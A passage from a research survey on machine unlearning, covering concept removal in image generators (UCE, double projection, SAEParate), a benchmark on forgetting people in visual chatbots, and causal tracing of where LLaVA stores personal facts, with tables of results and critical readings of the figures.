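In the example, $c_\perp$ is (0.64, −0.48), with length 0.8. The target's output makes the whole move and the preserved concept's output stays put, even though their embeddings have a cosine of 0.6. (The other projection in the method's name constructs the substitute $c^*$ from a set of safe concepts.)

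Overlap still makes the change larger, which can do more harm to concepts missing from the list. The size of the change is proportional to $1/\|c_\perp\|$, which is 1.25 here but would be 3.2 if the cosine were 0.95. If the target's embedding is a combination of the preserved ones, $c_\perp$ is zero and the method cannot remove the target without relaxing the constraint.

Zhang and colleagues removed ten kinds of object, one at a time, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from FLUX, a newer generator, then used an image classifier to check the generated images. The table gives averages in per cent, with the loss on other objects in percentage points.

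| | Stable Diffusion, target still recognised | Stable Diffusion, loss on other objects | FLUX, target still recognised | FLUX, loss on other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.9 | – | 90.6 | – |
| UCE | 7.8 | 6.7 | 23.9 | 2.2 |
| Double projection | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Much of UCE's disadvantage at removal in Stable Diffusion comes from its software, which edits only the last word of a name. Replacing "ball" with "sphere" turned "golf ball" into "golf sphere", and the classifier still recognised golf balls in 56% of the pictures. Excluding golf balls and cassette players, it recognised the removed object in an average of about 1.3% of pictures for UCE and 0.8% for double projection. Double projection's advantage in preserving other objects is more convincing, but this test was easier than removing horses while keeping mares, because churches, chain saws and parachutes have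 little in common.

Even the protected concepts were not perfectly preserved. CLIP's text encoder adds information about each word's position and the surrounding words, so "church" in a full prompt has a different embedding from the one on the protected list. Preserving the listed embedding exactly therefore does not guarantee that the concept is preserved exactly.

### Training features to be separate

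Another approach changes the features before removing any of them. An earlier method, SAeUron, fitted a sparse autoencoder to a generator's activations and suppressed the features most active for the target concept. Similar concepts often share features, so suppressing one concept can damage another. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAEParate, which trains the autoencoder to avoid this sharing. It adds a loss that makes feature patterns more similar for pictures of the same concept and less similar for pictures of different concepts. It also gives more weight to the parts of the picture that relate to the concept's name, and adds a nonlinear layer to the autoencoder's encoder.

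The hardest benchmark task was to remove one object in one style, such as dogs in cartoon style. SAeUron succeeded in 63.0% of cases, but accuracy was only 17.0% for other objects in the same style and 75.8% for the same object in other styles. For SAEParate, the three figures were 94.1%, 93.5% and 91.7%. In a smaller test on objects, the average similarity between the centres of different concepts' feature patterns fell from 0.73 to 0.06.

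Kim and colleagues also tested whether they could remove a concept for one gender while keeping it for the other. They trained the autoencoder on activations from ordinary captions and from prompts containing "naked woman" or "naked man", then suppressed the features for one of these two phrases. A detector counted exposed female and male body parts in images generated from sexual prompts.

| | Female detections | Male detections |
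|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 340 | 14 |
| "Naked woman" removed, SAeUron | 253 | 19 |
| "Naked woman" removed, SAEParate | 89 | 14 |
| "Naked man" removed, SAeUron | 242 | 15 |
| "Naked man" removed, SAEParate | 266 | 0 |

Removing the female variant with SAEParate cut female detections by 74%, from 340 to 89, and left the number of male detections unchanged. Removing the male variant eliminated male detections but also cut female ones by 22%. The original generator produced only 14 male detections, too few to show how reliably the method keeps or removes the male variant. The fall in female detections is much stronger evidence that it can remove a variant.

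Separation was also incomplete for close dog breeds. SAEParate removed all golden retrievers, but accuracy on 13 other breeds was 77.2%. SAeUron removed 75.0% of golden retrievers, and accuracy on the other breeds was 33.1%. SAEParate suppresses features only while the generator runs, so the generator still contains the removed concepts. In a test on objects, an attack that searched for prompts to bring back removed concepts reduced SAEParate's removal rate from 94.9% to 49.7%.

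### Four ways to recover a person

A visual chatbot can know someone's face, name, address and relatives, and each may lead to the others. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, built a benchmark called IDUnlearn-Bench around these links. They invented 60 people, each with 24 images and a written profile, and taught the profiles to chatbots through 10,050 questions and answers. After unlearning, 4,860 new questions test four kinds of recovery:

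- **Attribute access:** giving a fact about a person from their name, face or fingerprint.
- **Identity access:** naming the person from a fact, a record or an image.
- **Identity binding:** recognising that two pieces of evidence belong to the same person.
- **Identity reconstruction:** combining clues, such as a relationship and an occupation, to work out who someone is or how people are related.

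The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B when the forget set was five of the 60 people. The figures are percentages of questions about those five. MMUnlearner changes only the weights most relevant to the forget set, in either the language or the vision part of the model.

| | Attribute access | Identity access | Identity binding | Identity reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning the profiles | 8.1 | 13.6 | 0 | 28.9 |
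| After learning them | 98.6 | 70.0 | 65.0 | 71.1 |
| MMUnlearner, language | 14.3 | 20.0 | 77.5 | 33.3 |
| MMUnlearner, vision | 19.5 | 15.5 | 10.0 | 31.1 |

Changing the language part removed most of the facts, but the model linked evidence about the forgotten people more often than before. In the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B, the same method reduced attribute access from 98.6% to 44.8%, while binding stayed at 100% and reconstruction rose from 71.1% to 75.6%. Sun and colleagues conclude that current methods can remove facts about a person while leaving the model able to link evidence about that person.

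The rise in binding is weaker evidence than it looks, because the correct answer to every binding question is "yes". A model that had only become more likely to say "yes" would also score higher. This probably happened in the 2B model, where binding rose from 42.5% to 92.5% for the forgotten people but also from 34.1% to 73.6% for everyone else. It is a less likely explanation in the 8B model, where binding for everyone else fell from 52.3% to 30.2%. But the 8B scores for the forgotten people are consistent with only 40 questions, in which case the rise from 65.0% to 77.5% amounts to five more correct answers. Better evidence supports the less striking finding that binding and reconstruction persisted in the 4B model.

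Good scores for forgetting also came with damage to knowledge the model should have kept. In the 8B model, the vision version of MMUnlearner reduced binding to 10.0% for the forgotten people, but also to 5.7% for the people the model should have remembered, whose attribute access fell from 100% to 62.8%.

### Where LLaVA stores facts about people

A removal could do less damage if facts about people occupied their own part of the model. Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Identity Lives*, looked for such a part in LLaVA-1.5-7B, after fine-tuning had taught it facts about a set of people. Their main method, causal tracing, compares three runs of the model. In the first, the model sees a person's photograph and a question such as "Where does this person live?". In the second, another person's photograph replaces the first, which makes the correct answer less likely. The third repeats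 the second but restores one component's values from the first. If $S$ is the log-probability of the complete correct answer, the component's indirect effect is

$$\mathrm{IE}=S_{\text{restored}}-S_{\text{corrupted}}$$

A large value means that the answer depends on information in that component. Ko and colleagues repeated the test with names instead of photographs.

In the language model that follows CLIP's image encoder, the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process one position at a time, had their largest effects in layers 7 to 12 for faces and layers 0 to 5 for names. Attention, which passes information between positions, mattered most in later layers, just before the answer.

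A component can carry information without storing it, so the researchers also tested where the facts were stored by copying weights from the fine-tuned model into the original, which lacked them. Copying the MLP weights alone gave about 80% of the improvement from copying both MLP and attention weights. Copying the attention weights alone gave 58%, so the two hold partly overlapping information. The MLPs also had the least overlap between the weights that mattered for personal facts and those that mattered for visible details such as hair colour.

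When Ko and colleagues confined unlearning to the selected MLPs and trained the model to keep its answers about visible details, accuracy fell from 72.0% to 46.0% on questions about forgotten people and from 71.1% to 63.5% on questions about other people. Confining unlearning to these MLPs therefore helps to limit the damage to other knowledge but does not prevent it. The model had learned these facts through fine-tuning, and facts about celebrities learned from its original training data may be stored elsewhere.

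Tracing how the model produces an answer, such as a person's home city, does not show where it tells faces apart. Changing the language model's MLPs does not affect the image encoder's outputs or any face matching based on them, and neither does editing only CLIP's text encoder.
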